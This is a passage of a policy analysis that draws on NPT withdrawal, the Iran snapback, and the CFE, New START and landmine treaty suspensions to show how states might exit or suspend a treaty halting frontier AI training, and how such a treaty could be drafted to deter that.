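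- Civilian nuclear cooperation would become harder. Russia is involved in the Bushehr power plant, and Bayat thought that a formal exit could complicate such work legally and politically.
- Iran's leaders disagree. Rahman Ghahremanpour, an analyst in Tehran, said that withdrawal had often come up but had never become government policy.

The ambiguity is valuable because Iran may still have uranium that is close to weapons grade. Before the 2025 strikes, it held about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade and enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors have been unable to verify where much of it is.

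The notice period seems to discourage Iran from leaving, although it did not stop North Korea in 2003. The length of the notice explains only part of the difference. Iran's enemies have shown that they will use force, and they would have time to prepare during the notice period. North Korea gave one day's notice, had thousands of artillery guns within range of Seoul and faced an American government that was occupied elsewhere.

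### What a threat to leave is worth

Bayat and Ghahremanpour both think Iran's threats to leave the treaty are mainly meant to extract concessions from the United States and Europe. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found the same pattern in international organisations, where states carry out only about one threat in ten.

A state can gain by threatening to leave a treaty even when it would lose by leaving. Suppose that leaving would make the state worse off by 20 on balance and the other members worse off by 200. The state would rather stay, but if the others think there is a 25% chance that it will leave, their expected loss is 50. They would gain by offering any concession worth less than that to keep it in, so the state could get up to 50 for staying, which it already preferred to do. If the others learned that the state would lose by leaving, they could refuse to offer anything, so the state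 has a reason to hide this.

Iran's withdrawal bills make sense as an attempt to raise that 25%. They take little effort to draft, they let parliament appear ready to act within days, and they leave the final decision to leaders who can keep postponing it. But this is an inference, and a government that intended to leave would prepare the same bills.

Threatening to leave the treaty has had mixed results. North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal in 1993 after the United States agreed to talks, and the following year it obtained oil and the promise of two reactors. The threat helped, but the United States probably made the deal mostly to stop plutonium production. It is harder to identify anything Iran has gained from more than twenty years of threats, which did not prevent the sanctions, the bombing or the IAEA's referral in September 2026. Iran's opponents might have treated it even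 more harshly without the threats, but a simpler explanation is that other governments see how dangerous leaving would be for Iran and so discount them.

A conditional halt would give states better opportunities for this kind of bargaining. Before activation, a government could warn that it would leave if the institutes made a finding against its companies' models, and the threat might delay the finding. After activation, an exit would hurt the other members far more, since they might have to restart their own dangerous training. If they made concessions to prevent it, every member would learn that threats to leave work.

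### Weak states and strong ones

These cases differ from an AI halt mainly in the balance of power. North Korea and Iran faced stronger states that could offer them oil and reactors, cut off their trade or threaten their leaders with war, and North Korea still left the treaty. A halt must bind the United States and China, and no stronger state exists to put similar pressure on them or offer them similar inducements.

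In November 2026 President Trump said that at a summit in Shenzhen he had discussed with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping how to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. The three nuclear powers could discuss restraining Iran without limiting their own arsenals. In an AI halt, by contrast, the United States and China would be the main enforcers and would also have the most to gain from breaking it.

Fear of attack may be Iran's strongest reason to stay in the NPT, but it would do little to keep the United States or China in an AI halt. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, it would not expect China to bomb its data centres, but it might well expect China to resume training. That could be a better deterrent in some ways, since a renewed race is a more believable response than a war between nuclear powers, but it would also end the halt. Few of the NPT's parties had any reason to follow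 North Korea out, whereas if either leading AI power left a halt, the other would immediately have a reason to leave too.

The two cases are a closer guide to how smaller members might behave. A middle-sized country with a few large data centres could face pressure from both great powers, as Iran does, and might find a powerful protector, as North Korea did. It would also have a reason to do as Iran does now and remain a party while restricting the inspectors and keeping the threat of withdrawal in reserve.

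## Could leaving be made to trigger penalties automatically?

The Security Council took 45 months to penalise North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the NPT, because every response needed a new agreement among governments that disagreed. Several diplomats and analysts have since proposed automatic penalties, fixed in advance, that would follow exit or breach without a new political decision. Governments have never adopted one for leaving the NPT, but they did create one for breaches of Iran's 2015 nuclear deal, and three European governments triggered it in 2025.

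### Goldschmidt's resolution

The most developed proposal comes from Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's work on safeguards when North Korea left the NPT. Safeguards are the inspections and accounts the agency uses to check that nuclear material is not going into weapons. In *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal*, Goldschmidt (2020) accepts that states cannot be denied the right to leave, since the treaty plainly grants it, but he wants to discourage them from using it.

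Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can impose binding measures only after it determines that a situation threatens or breaches the peace. If a state gave notice of withdrawal today, the Council would have to agree first that the withdrawal was a threat and then on how to respond. Any of the five permanent members could veto either decision.

Goldschmidt would have the Council adopt a binding resolution before any particular country gives notice. As Ford describes the plan, the resolution would name no country and would have four main effects:

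- Any notice of withdrawal from the NPT would count as a threat to international peace, so the Council would not have to argue about that later.
- The departing state's most sensitive facilities, such as enrichment plants, would stay under "irreversible" safeguards. The usual safeguards agreement ends when a state leaves the NPT, but an older type does not depend on membership.
- The state could not use any material or facility that had been under safeguards to make weapons.
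- The IAEA would gain wider inspection rights in any state that it found in breach of its safeguards agreement.

If a state with an enrichment plant gave notice under these rules, it would be free of the NPT three months later, but the Council's resolution would still bind it as a member of the UN, and inspectors would have a right to stay. If it expelled them, it would be defying the Council, but the Council would still have to vote on sanctions, and a permanent member could veto them. So the plan makes the finding of a threat and the restrictions automatic, but not the penalties.

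Goldschmidt also offered a narrower version, which would apply only if the IAEA had already found the departing state in violation of its safeguards agreement. It would have covered North Korea and would cover Iran now, but it would spare a state with a clean record that felt threatened by a neighbour. This limit does little harm in the nuclear case, because a state that wants a bomb has often broken the rules before it leaves.

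An AI halt is different because a government could comply until the day its exit took effect and only then start training. The narrower version would not cover this case, so a halt would need the broader version, which governments find harder to accept.

Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, wanted much harsher penalties for a state that breaks its safeguards agreement and refuses to put matters right. Ford (2009), in *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”*, quotes his timetable. The Council would demand compliance in the first week, suspend all trade with the country in the third, stop commercial flights in the fifth, impose a blockade in the seventh and take military action in the ninth. These penalties really would be automatic, but it is hard to imagine the Council's five permanent members agreeing now to a future war against an unnamed country.

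### What governments proposed

Governments have mostly tried to take back what a state gained from membership. France argued that a state that violates the treaty should not escape responsibility by leaving it. Germany wanted a state that left to use the material and technology it had obtained as a party only for peaceful purposes. Luxembourg would have extended this restriction to all the nuclear material and facilities the state already had, and kept them under safeguards. In 2008 the United States and South Korea called on all countries to stop nuclear cooperation with any state that left, and South Korea also wanted such a state to return or eliminate what it had acquired.

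The United States had already presented a long list of measures in 2005, at one of the review conferences that the NPT's parties hold roughly every five years. Cirincione (2005), in *No Easy Out*, endorsed the list and noted that it closely matched the recommendations of the Carnegie Endowment, the Washington research institute where he worked. Under the proposal, a notice of withdrawal would be enough to justify suspending nuclear supplies, so the pressure would begin during the notice period. Countries with the means could also use their intelligence services to monitor the departing state and try to intercept secret transfers. The American delegate, Sally Horn, still called withdrawal a sovereign right, but added that the other parties had their own sovereign right to consider what it meant for their security.

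Two groups of countries without nuclear weapons have continued to raise the subject. One, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, has twelve members, including Japan, Germany, Nigeria and Turkey. Its *Consequences of the exercise of the right of withdrawal* (2022) proposed that export contracts should let the supplier reclaim its equipment and material, along with any plutonium or enriched uranium made with them. It also held that a notice of withdrawal is invalid unless it meets all the treaty's requirements, whereas Joyner and Asada think that a defective notice still takes effect. The Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026) keeps the supplier's right to reclaim goods and the lasting safeguards but leaves out the claim about invalid notices.

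The other group, the Vienna Group of Ten, has eleven mostly European members. In *Addressing “Vienna issues”* (2024), it came a little closer to Goldschmidt, writing that withdrawal "could constitute a threat to international peace and security". The word "could" leaves the Council to decide each case when it arises.

| Measure | Supporters include | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every notice of withdrawal as a threat to peace | Goldschmidt | The Security Council |
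| Keep safeguards in force after exit | Goldschmidt, Luxembourg, the United States and South Korea, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative | The Security Council, or supplier and buyer in their contract |
| Return supplied items | The United States, South Korea, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative | Supplier and buyer in their contract |
| End nuclear trade | The United States and South Korea | Each supplier |

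The contract terms are the easiest of these measures to achieve because suppliers can adopt them without a UN vote. But they cover only what a state has imported and what it has made with those imports. Suppliers would have recovered little from North Korea under such terms, because it built its own reactor.

### What the Council adopted

The Security Council took up some of these ideas in Resolution 1887, which it passed in September 2009 at a summit chaired by President Obama. The resolution "encouraged" states to make a right of return a condition of their nuclear exports and "urged" them to require safeguards that would continue even if the buyer ended its agreement with the IAEA, but this wording did not oblige them to do either. McGrath and Savvidis, in *UNSC Resolution 1887 Part 2*, trace the wording to US nuclear export law, so the United States was largely recommending its own practice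 to other states.

The Council also undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay", including the departing state's reasons. It did not say in advance that a withdrawal would be a threat to peace, and it attached no consequence to one. McGrath and Savvidis welcome the attention to reasons, because a state that had fully complied might leave after a rival had broken the treaty. The resolution still went further than many non-aligned states wanted. Some saw such Western proposals as attempts to reinterpret the NPT or get round its amendment procedure.

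Ford, writing more than a decade later, could find no other action that governments had taken along these lines.

### Why the stronger proposals failed

A state that may want to leave one day has a reason to oppose penalties for leaving. Ford puts Iran in this category, along with Saudi Arabia and Turkey, whose leaders have publicly raised the possibility of acquiring nuclear weapons. But Turkey belongs to the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative and has put its name to both of the group's papers. Either Ford has misjudged Turkey, or a government can recommend penalties that it doesn't expect anyone to adopt.

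Ford also blames Russia and China. Whether or not he is right about their motives, they had a clear reason to resist Goldschmidt's resolution. It would oblige them to give up, for every future case, part of the veto they can use to protect a friendly government.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, objects more on principle. The five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons promised to pursue disarmament, and many non-aligned governments think they have not done so. Making withdrawal harder would lock the other parties into a bargain that, in these governments' view, the nuclear powers have not kept. Western governments often stressed that they only wanted to deter states that had violated the treaty from leaving, but this did not persuade the non-aligned countries. Ford thinks they misread the treaty's history, though he accepts that they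 are sincere. Countries without advanced AI companies could make a similar complaint about a halt that left the leaders permanently ahead.

Ford shares some of the doubts. He thinks it unfair to change the terms after a state has ratified a treaty with an express right to leave. He also thinks that an exit could be justified, for example if Poland, South Korea or Taiwan faced invasion after American security guarantees had collapsed. He says the International Court of Justice made clear in 1996 that a state may even use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake. That overstates the opinion, in which the Court said it could not conclude definitively whether such use would be lawful. But his argument does not depend on the Court, since a country about to be conquered could obviously claim that its supreme interests were in jeopardy. He adds that no state that has left or threatened to leave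 has been anywhere near this position, so he favours deterring almost every withdrawal.

A new treaty would avoid the complaint about unfairness, because governments would know the penalty before they signed. It would be harder to deal with justified exits. If China trained a model in secret during a halt and the United States left in response, an automatic penalty would punish the United States for reacting to China's breach. Negotiators could include a waiver for cases where another party broke the treaty first, but somebody would have to establish the breach.

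### The 2026 review conference

Supporters of stronger rules had another chance at the review conference in New York in April and May 2026. A review conference can only make recommendations on such matters, and by custom it adopts them by consensus, so any of the 191 parties can block one, including a state that might want to leave. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had.

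Penalties for withdrawal do not seem to have been an important issue at the conference. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* describes the main disputes over the 13 May draft, which were about Iran, North Korea, attacks on nuclear plants, nuclear testing and disarmament. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, then shortened the text drastically, from 93 operative paragraphs in the second revision to 45 in the third, by the count in Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026). The last draft had sections on disarmament, non-proliferation, the Middle East, peaceful uses and the review process, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). None was specifically about withdrawal.

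The delegates could not even agree on what to say about North Korea, the one state that had announced its exit. Early drafts called for the denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Viet dropped the paragraph on North Korea in the final round, apparently because Russia objected. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also reports that Russia pushed for the deletion, over South Korea's protests.

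The conference broke down mainly over a line stating that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping it and Iran refused to accept it. A general rule on withdrawal would have had little chance, because Iran was the obvious candidate to leave and every delegation would have read the rule as being about Iran. States should agree on penalties before anyone knows who will face them, which for a conditional halt means before activation.

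### Who decides that the penalty applies?

In his 2009 essay, Ford raised the more basic objection that governments wanting to protect a friend would shift their efforts from the Security Council to the IAEA's board. Under both Goldschmidt's and Ramberg's plans, penalties for violators would begin when the board found a state in breach, so its vote would become the real decision on sanctions or, in Ramberg's version, on war.

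Ford attended board meetings on Iran from 2003 as an American official. He recalls that members argued for more than three years before reporting Iran to the Council, although the agency's statute required a report. The board would probably be even more reluctant if its vote imposed sanctions rather than only passing the matter on. Ford was hardly neutral, since his government was pressing for the referral and had just invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. The board also has a clear advantage over the Council because no member has a veto. The board found Iran in breach in June 2025 and referred it to the Council in September 2026 despite opposition.

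A conditional halt would have this problem twice, because it would need one finding to activate it and another to establish that a state had broken it. The harsher the automatic penalty, the more a government would do to prevent the second finding. If national institutes made these findings, as Scholefield and colleagues propose, a government could pressure its own staff.

Ford also warns against letting a state escape the penalty by correcting its breach. When inspectors discovered a secret Iranian site, Iran usually let them in eventually and kept whatever was still there. He compares this to letting a caught burglar pay for the stolen goods. A state caught training a forbidden model could stop the run, apologise and keep the partly trained model. A penalty would deter such a state only if the state also had to give up what it had gained.

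According to the essay, automatic penalties would also reverse the effect of the veto. The five permanent members must normally all at least acquiesce before the Council can act, but they would all have to acquiesce to stop a penalty that applied automatically. Ford doubted that Russia and China would ever agree to such a system, though six years later they agreed to one for a single country.

### How the snapback reversed the veto

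In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and lifted the UN sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. The negotiators therefore turned the vote around in a procedure known as the snapback:

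1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be a significant failure by another participant to carry out its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days in which to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return when the 30 days end.

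Any permanent member could restore the sanctions on its own by vetoing the resolution in the second step. This helped the accuser, whereas a veto in ordinary Council business protects the accused state.

As a rough calculation, suppose that each permanent member independently has a 60% chance of favouring a penalty, and ignore the Council's ten elected members. Under the ordinary rule all five must favour it, so the chance of a penalty is 0.6^5, or about 8%. Under the snapback the penalty fails only if all five oppose it, so the chance is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%. Real governments do not decide independently, but even if the five voted as two solid blocs, the chances would be 36% and 84%. The danger of the snapback is that a penalty could take effect even if four of the five thought it unjustified.

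Russia and China had reasons to accept the snapback in 2015 that would not apply to a halt. It applied only to Iran, would restore only sanctions they had already voted for, and was due to expire after ten years. It also could not restore sanctions against any permanent member of the Security Council, so the United States faced no automatic penalty when it left the deal in 2018.

### The snapback in use

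The United States was the first to try the procedure. It had left the deal in 2018, but in August 2020 it notified the Council of Iranian violations, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected this, and the Council's president took no action. The Trump administration declared in September that the sanctions had returned, but hardly any other government agreed, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021. The drafters had not made clear whether a state that left the deal would lose the right to enforce it.

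France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's enrichment of uranium far beyond the agreed limits. They offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not do enough to satisfy them.

On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also received four votes. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27 September, 30 days after the procedure began. They included asset freezes, an embargo on heavy weapons, a ban on enrichment and limits on missile work.

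Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and not completed its procedure for settling disputes, so their notice had no legal effect. In October the two governments joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule. They also opposed reviving the UN committee and the panel of experts that had monitored the earlier sanctions.

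The European Union and Britain also restored their own sanctions, which did not require Russian or Chinese consent. The snapback prevented Russia and China from vetoing the UN sanctions, but it could not make them comply. The arms embargo depended on their compliance, because they are the countries most likely to sell Iran heavy weapons.

Its effect on Iran is harder to judge, since Israel and the United States had bombed the country shortly before and did so again a few months later. The renewed sanctions did not bring back full inspections. They did not drive Iran out of the NPT either, although Iranian politicians had threatened to leave if the Europeans went ahead. Reimposing the sanctions also used up the three governments' leverage. If a penalty rose in steps, governments would still have something to threaten after the first step.

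### What a new treaty could include

The most useful lesson for a halt may be that exit is much easier to penalise automatically than breach. The departing government itself sends the notice of withdrawal, so no inspector or board has to establish that it is leaving, and Ford's objection about who declares the trigger largely disappears. Negotiators could agree that certain penalties would begin when a notice arrives, grow until the withdrawal takes effect, and end if the state revokes its notice.

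The treaty could also make penalties apply unless the other parties vote to lift them, as Resolution 2231 did. The departing state should have no vote, and the text should say that once it has left, it can no longer trigger penalties against others. Requiring unanimity to lift a penalty would be risky in a treaty between rivals, because either the United States or China could then keep the other under penalty indefinitely. It would be safer to let a large majority of the remaining parties lift the penalty, which they could do if they thought the exit was justified.

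Goldschmidt's lasting safeguards would be easier to include in a new treaty than to add to the NPT. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty to set duties that outlast withdrawal, so a halt treaty could require a departing state to keep admitting inspectors to its data centres for, say, two years after its exit. The state might still expel them, but doing so would clearly breach the treaty and warn everyone else.

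None of this would force the United States or China to accept a penalty. The parties would do better to rely on measures each can carry out alone. Ford recommends something similar for the NPT, where he thinks agreement on a general rule is unlikely, though he would not give up hope of one. He wants like-minded governments to pass national laws that make sanctions mandatory when a state leaves after violating the treaty, or when its exit threatens their security. He concedes that this would be weaker than a binding Council resolution. Under a halt, each party could pass such a law when it ratified the treaty, and a government that later wanted to excuse a departing state would have to ask its legislature to change the law. This would work only if the law gave the government no easy waiver, and American presidents usually insist on one in sanctions laws.

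Penalties triggered by a withdrawal notice also give a government a reason never to send one. It could say it was still committed to the agreement, suspend its duties temporarily and restart its data centres. The other parties would then have to prove a breach and would face the problem Ford described.

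## Can a state stop complying without leaving?

Governments have used suspension to stop carrying out a treaty without leaving it. Russia has done this with two arms-control treaties and Ukraine with a third. Other parties objected each time, but this did not bring either state back into compliance.

### What the law allows

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets a state suspend a treaty only on grounds found in the treaty or in the Convention itself. Apart from another party's material breach and a fundamental change of circumstances, the main grounds are these:

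- Article 57 allows suspension if the treaty provides for it, or at any time if all the parties consent.
- Article 58 lets some of the parties suspend a treaty among themselves, unless the treaty prohibits this. The suspension must leave the other parties' rights intact and be compatible with the treaty's purpose. The United States and China could not use this article to resume training together, because every other party would lose the protection that the halt was meant to give.

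Under Article 72, a lawful suspension frees the state from performing the treaty while the suspension lasts, but the state must avoid acts "tending to obstruct the resumption" of the treaty. Under a halt, this would arguably rule out the training run the state wanted to carry out, because it could hardly undo the run afterwards. Shutting out inspectors would be easier to reverse, since the state could readmit them after six months.

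Most arms-control treaties have an exit clause but say nothing about suspension, and lawyers interpret that silence in two ways. Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, sets out both in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). The first is that a state that may leave for good may also take the milder step of leaving temporarily. The second is that suspension is an exception to the duty to carry out a treaty, so a treaty that does not mention it does not allow it.

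Kolb accepts the first argument only if the state also meets the conditions for withdrawal. That seems right, since otherwise any government could skip the notice period by calling its exit temporary. Under this condition, a halt treaty that requires three months' notice of withdrawal would also require three months' notice of suspension.

A government in a hurry would probably claim changed circumstances instead. It would normally have to wait three months, but Article 65 makes an exception for "cases of special urgency", which a government worried about a rival's AI would certainly invoke. The claim of changed circumstances would be weak in court. According to Kolb, no international tribunal has found a fundamental change of circumstances since the Convention came into force.

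### Sixteen years as a party in name

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited how many tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters states could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. The parties exchanged detailed data every year and inspected one another's bases. In 1999 they agreed on an updated version, but NATO members refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova.

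Russia announced in July 2007 that it would suspend the treaty, and the suspension took effect on 12 December. The treaty allowed withdrawal over extraordinary events with 150 days' notice, but had no provision for suspension. Russia gave 150 days' notice anyway, much as Kolb's reading would require. It then stopped sending data, refused inspections and said the limits no longer bound it, although it denied planning a large build-up.

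NATO members kept meeting their treaty obligations to Russia for almost four years after it stopped complying. In November 2011 the United States and its allies stopped giving Russia their data, but kept exchanging it with the other parties. Russia attended the treaty's consultative group until March 2015 and formally left on 7 November 2023, almost sixteen years after it stopped complying.

NATO governments announced the same day that they would suspend the treaty too. The United States cited a fundamental change of circumstances, an argument it had rejected nine months earlier when Russia used it to suspend another treaty. The American claim was much stronger, because Russia had left the treaty and invaded another party to it. Still, governments on both sides found a legal ground for suspension when they wanted one.

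Ukraine, which Russia had invaded, kept some of its CFE commitments for longer. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Suspends Document Setting Limits Under Treaty on Conventional Armaments* reported in September 2026 that Ukraine had suspended a 1996 document setting additional limits on weapons in the treaty's flank zone.

Russia never got NATO to ratify the updated treaty it wanted, but it suffered little for suspending its participation in the original one. NATO could be patient because its members held far fewer weapons than the treaty allowed. Under an AI halt, governments with idle data centres would be much less patient with a state that stopped complying.

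### New START without inspections

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It also allowed each side 18 inspections a year and required both to exchange data every six months and notify each other when they moved certain weapons. By February 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to the American Journal of International Law's *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

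Verification broke down well before the suspension. The two governments paused inspections by agreement in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States asked to resume them in August 2022, Russia used a clause on temporary exemptions to close all its sites to inspection. It argued that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out. The United States replied that the clause covered only specific problems at specific sites, and in January 2023 it formally found Russia in breach.

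Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023, and it took effect a week later, whereas withdrawal would have taken three months. The Russian foreign ministry accused the United States of a material breach and claimed that circumstances had fundamentally changed because the United States was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits and keep announcing missile launches. Because it had suspended the whole treaty, the promise on numbers was a political one that it could drop without notice.

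The United States called the suspension legally invalid, which meant that both countries were still bound. American officials therefore responded with countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that a state may take to push another back into compliance. They had to be proportionate and reversible. The United States withheld its data update in March 2023 and stopped its routine notifications in June, though it voluntarily published its warhead total in May.

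Satellite images could still show missile silos, submarines and bombers, but not how many warheads each missile carried. Inspectors used to check this by choosing one missile at a base and counting its warheads. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported a total of 1,549 warheads, one below the limit.

In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the US State Department could still say with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024, but it said Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. It did not find that Russia's breaches threatened American security. The United States could tolerate the uncertainty because a few extra warheads among some 1,500 would change very little.

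In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The United States never formally answered, and President Trump rejected the offer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites a report from that day that the two sides had talked overnight about observing the limits informally, but the White House press secretary said she knew of no such agreement (The War Zone (2026)).

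No treaty has limited the two arsenals since then. *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits* (Wolf, 2026) reported six days after the expiry that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, though no inspections back that promise. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). At their summit in November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

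Russia therefore spent the last three years of New START inside a treaty that it had suspended, and never had to withdraw.

### Ukraine and the exit it could not use

The landmine treaty does not let a withdrawal take effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states could leave because they were at peace, but Ukraine could not. Its president signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, but Ukraine notified the United Nations of a suspension instead. The notice was dated 21 July and listed 17 July as the start of the suspension, so the other parties got no warning.

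Ukraine's foreign ministry said that Russia, which never joined the treaty, had gained an "asymmetric advantage" by using mines on a massive scale (Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025)). A draft law set out the legal argument that circumstances had fundamentally changed since Ukraine joined. According to the draft, Ukraine had relied on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and so could not have foreseen a Russian invasion.

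Human Rights Watch (2025) rejects this because the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances", and a state that joins a treaty on weapons of war must expect that it may one day be at war. It also argues that the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances does not apply to armed conflict. This second argument is weaker than it seems, because Article 73 says only that the Convention does not "prejudge" questions arising from an outbreak of hostilities. That leaves them to other rules of law without deciding them against Ukraine.

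Kolb is more sympathetic. He points out that the Convention excludes changes the parties actually foresaw, not those they merely could have foreseen. He thinks Ukraine may have an arguable, though uncertain, case. But he concludes that Ukraine could not suspend the treaty immediately on its own, because the Convention requires a procedure involving the other parties.

Those parties met in December 2025 and concluded that the treaty does not permit suspension. At least six of them, including Norway, Switzerland and Colombia, had already formally objected, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. The parties called on Ukraine to keep engaging with them as a member but threatened no penalty. A year later, Ukraine still said it had suspended the treaty for the duration of the war (Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026)).

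A halt treaty that barred withdrawal during the halt might have the same result. A government that thought its survival was at stake would look for another way out, and would probably call it a suspension.

### Why suspension is attractive

| Treaty | Suspension announced | Took effect | What the state stopped doing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFE | July 2007 | 12 December 2007 | Sending data, admitting inspectors, accepting the limits | Russia formally left in November 2023 |
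| New START | 21 February 2023 | 28 February 2023 | Sending data and most notifications (it had already closed its sites to inspectors) | The treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Landmine treaty | 21 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | Accepting any of the treaty's duties | Still in place in December 2026 |

The most obvious advantage of suspension is speed. The two more recent suspensions took effect either before they were announced or within a week afterwards, whereas withdrawal would have taken months or been impossible.

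Suspension may also keep the other side bound. If Russia had withdrawn from New START, the United States would have been free to add warheads once the treaty ended. Russia only suspended the treaty, and the United States insisted that it was still in force, so both governments continued to recognise the limits until it expired. A government under an AI halt would value this highly, because its gain from training depends on its rivals not training.

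A government can also reverse a suspension more easily than a withdrawal. It can bring a suspended treaty back into operation with just an announcement, but after withdrawing it may have to negotiate its return and ask its legislature to ratify the treaty again. Russia stressed that its suspension of New START was reversible. Bugos (2023) reported in *Russia Suspends New START* that Russia's conditions for returning included an end to American support for Ukraine.

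Russia's suspension failed as a bargaining tactic. The United States did not cut off its support for Ukraine, and the Polish institute PISM's *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023) argued that an arms race would hurt Russia more than the United States, so the threat behind the suspension was weak. A state that suspended its participation in an AI halt would have more leverage, because the other parties would have only months to decide whether it was bluffing.

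It is harder to tell whether suspension attracts less blame. Switzerland told Ukraine that Ukraine's suspension had no legal effect, but condemned Russia's war in the same statement, and even critics of Ukraine's decision recognised its predicament. They might have been just as gentle about a withdrawal, though. Russia was already under heavy sanctions when it suspended New START, so other governments had few penalties left to add.

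### How a halt could end without anyone leaving

Four months into an AI halt, a government could announce that it will train no forbidden models but will admit no more inspectors until a rival lifts its export controls. It would still be in the treaty, and nobody could show that it had broken the central promise. Russia took almost exactly this position on New START.

New START lasted almost six years without inspections because the United States already had years of Russian data, its satellites could see the missiles, and a small violation did not matter. Under an AI halt, satellites may reveal little about what a data centre is training, and a single secret training run could be enough to defeat the halt's purpose.

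Declarations would also go out of date much faster. Russia's last declaration was 41 months old when New START expired. If computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, a declaration of a country's AI chips would be out of date by a factor of more than 100 after the same period.

The payoffs in that model show how ending inspections could change a government's decision. Complying is worth 2.5, cheating successfully 3.2, and cheating but being caught in time 1.0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of timely detection is 60% with inspectors and 15% without them.

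| | Chance of timely detection | Average payoff from cheating | Payoff from complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| With inspectors | 60% | 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 3.2 = 1.88 | 2.5 |
| Without inspectors | 15% | 0.15 × 1.0 + 0.85 × 3.2 = 2.87 | 2.5 |

A government might therefore suspend inspections without planning to cheat, perhaps only to gain leverage over trade, and later find that cheating had become worthwhile.

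Its rival would see the same change. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a government that thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad as victory would be good should keep pausing only if it is at least 79% sure the other side is pausing too. If the loss of inspections cut its confidence from 95% to 60%, it would resume training. A government that thought a catastrophe would be five times as bad would keep pausing, because it would need to be only 20% sure. Whether the halt outlasted the inspections would therefore depend largely on how much the remaining parties feared a catastrophe.

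The American response to Russia would be a poor model for an AI halt. The United States considered it proportionate and lawful to withhold data in return, but doing so left both sides knowing less. If the United States expelled Chinese inspectors because China had expelled American ones, each government would have to guess what the other was training. The injured party would do better to keep its own data centres open to inspection and retaliate by restricting trade or chip supplies.

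### Drafting against suspension

Negotiators could write that no party may suspend the treaty, which would defeat the argument that a right to leave includes a right to leave temporarily. The treaty could also list the events that a government might later call a change of circumstances, such as activation itself, a rival's progress or heavy economic losses. If Kolb is right that the test is whether the parties actually foresaw a change, the list would prove that they foresaw these events.

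The ban, like an automatic penalty, would need an exception for a state whose rival had verifiably broken the halt. The Vienna Convention lets treaties set their own rules on breach. But even a well-drafted ban would have limited force. The parties to the landmine treaty agreed broadly enough to put their ruling in a final report, and Ukraine still did not return to compliance.

A stronger clause would treat the loss of verification as withdrawal. If a party refused inspectors for, say, 14 days, it would count as having given notice, and any penalties for withdrawal would begin. The other parties could act without first proving that the state had cheated, because a refused inspection is much easier to establish than a secret training run.

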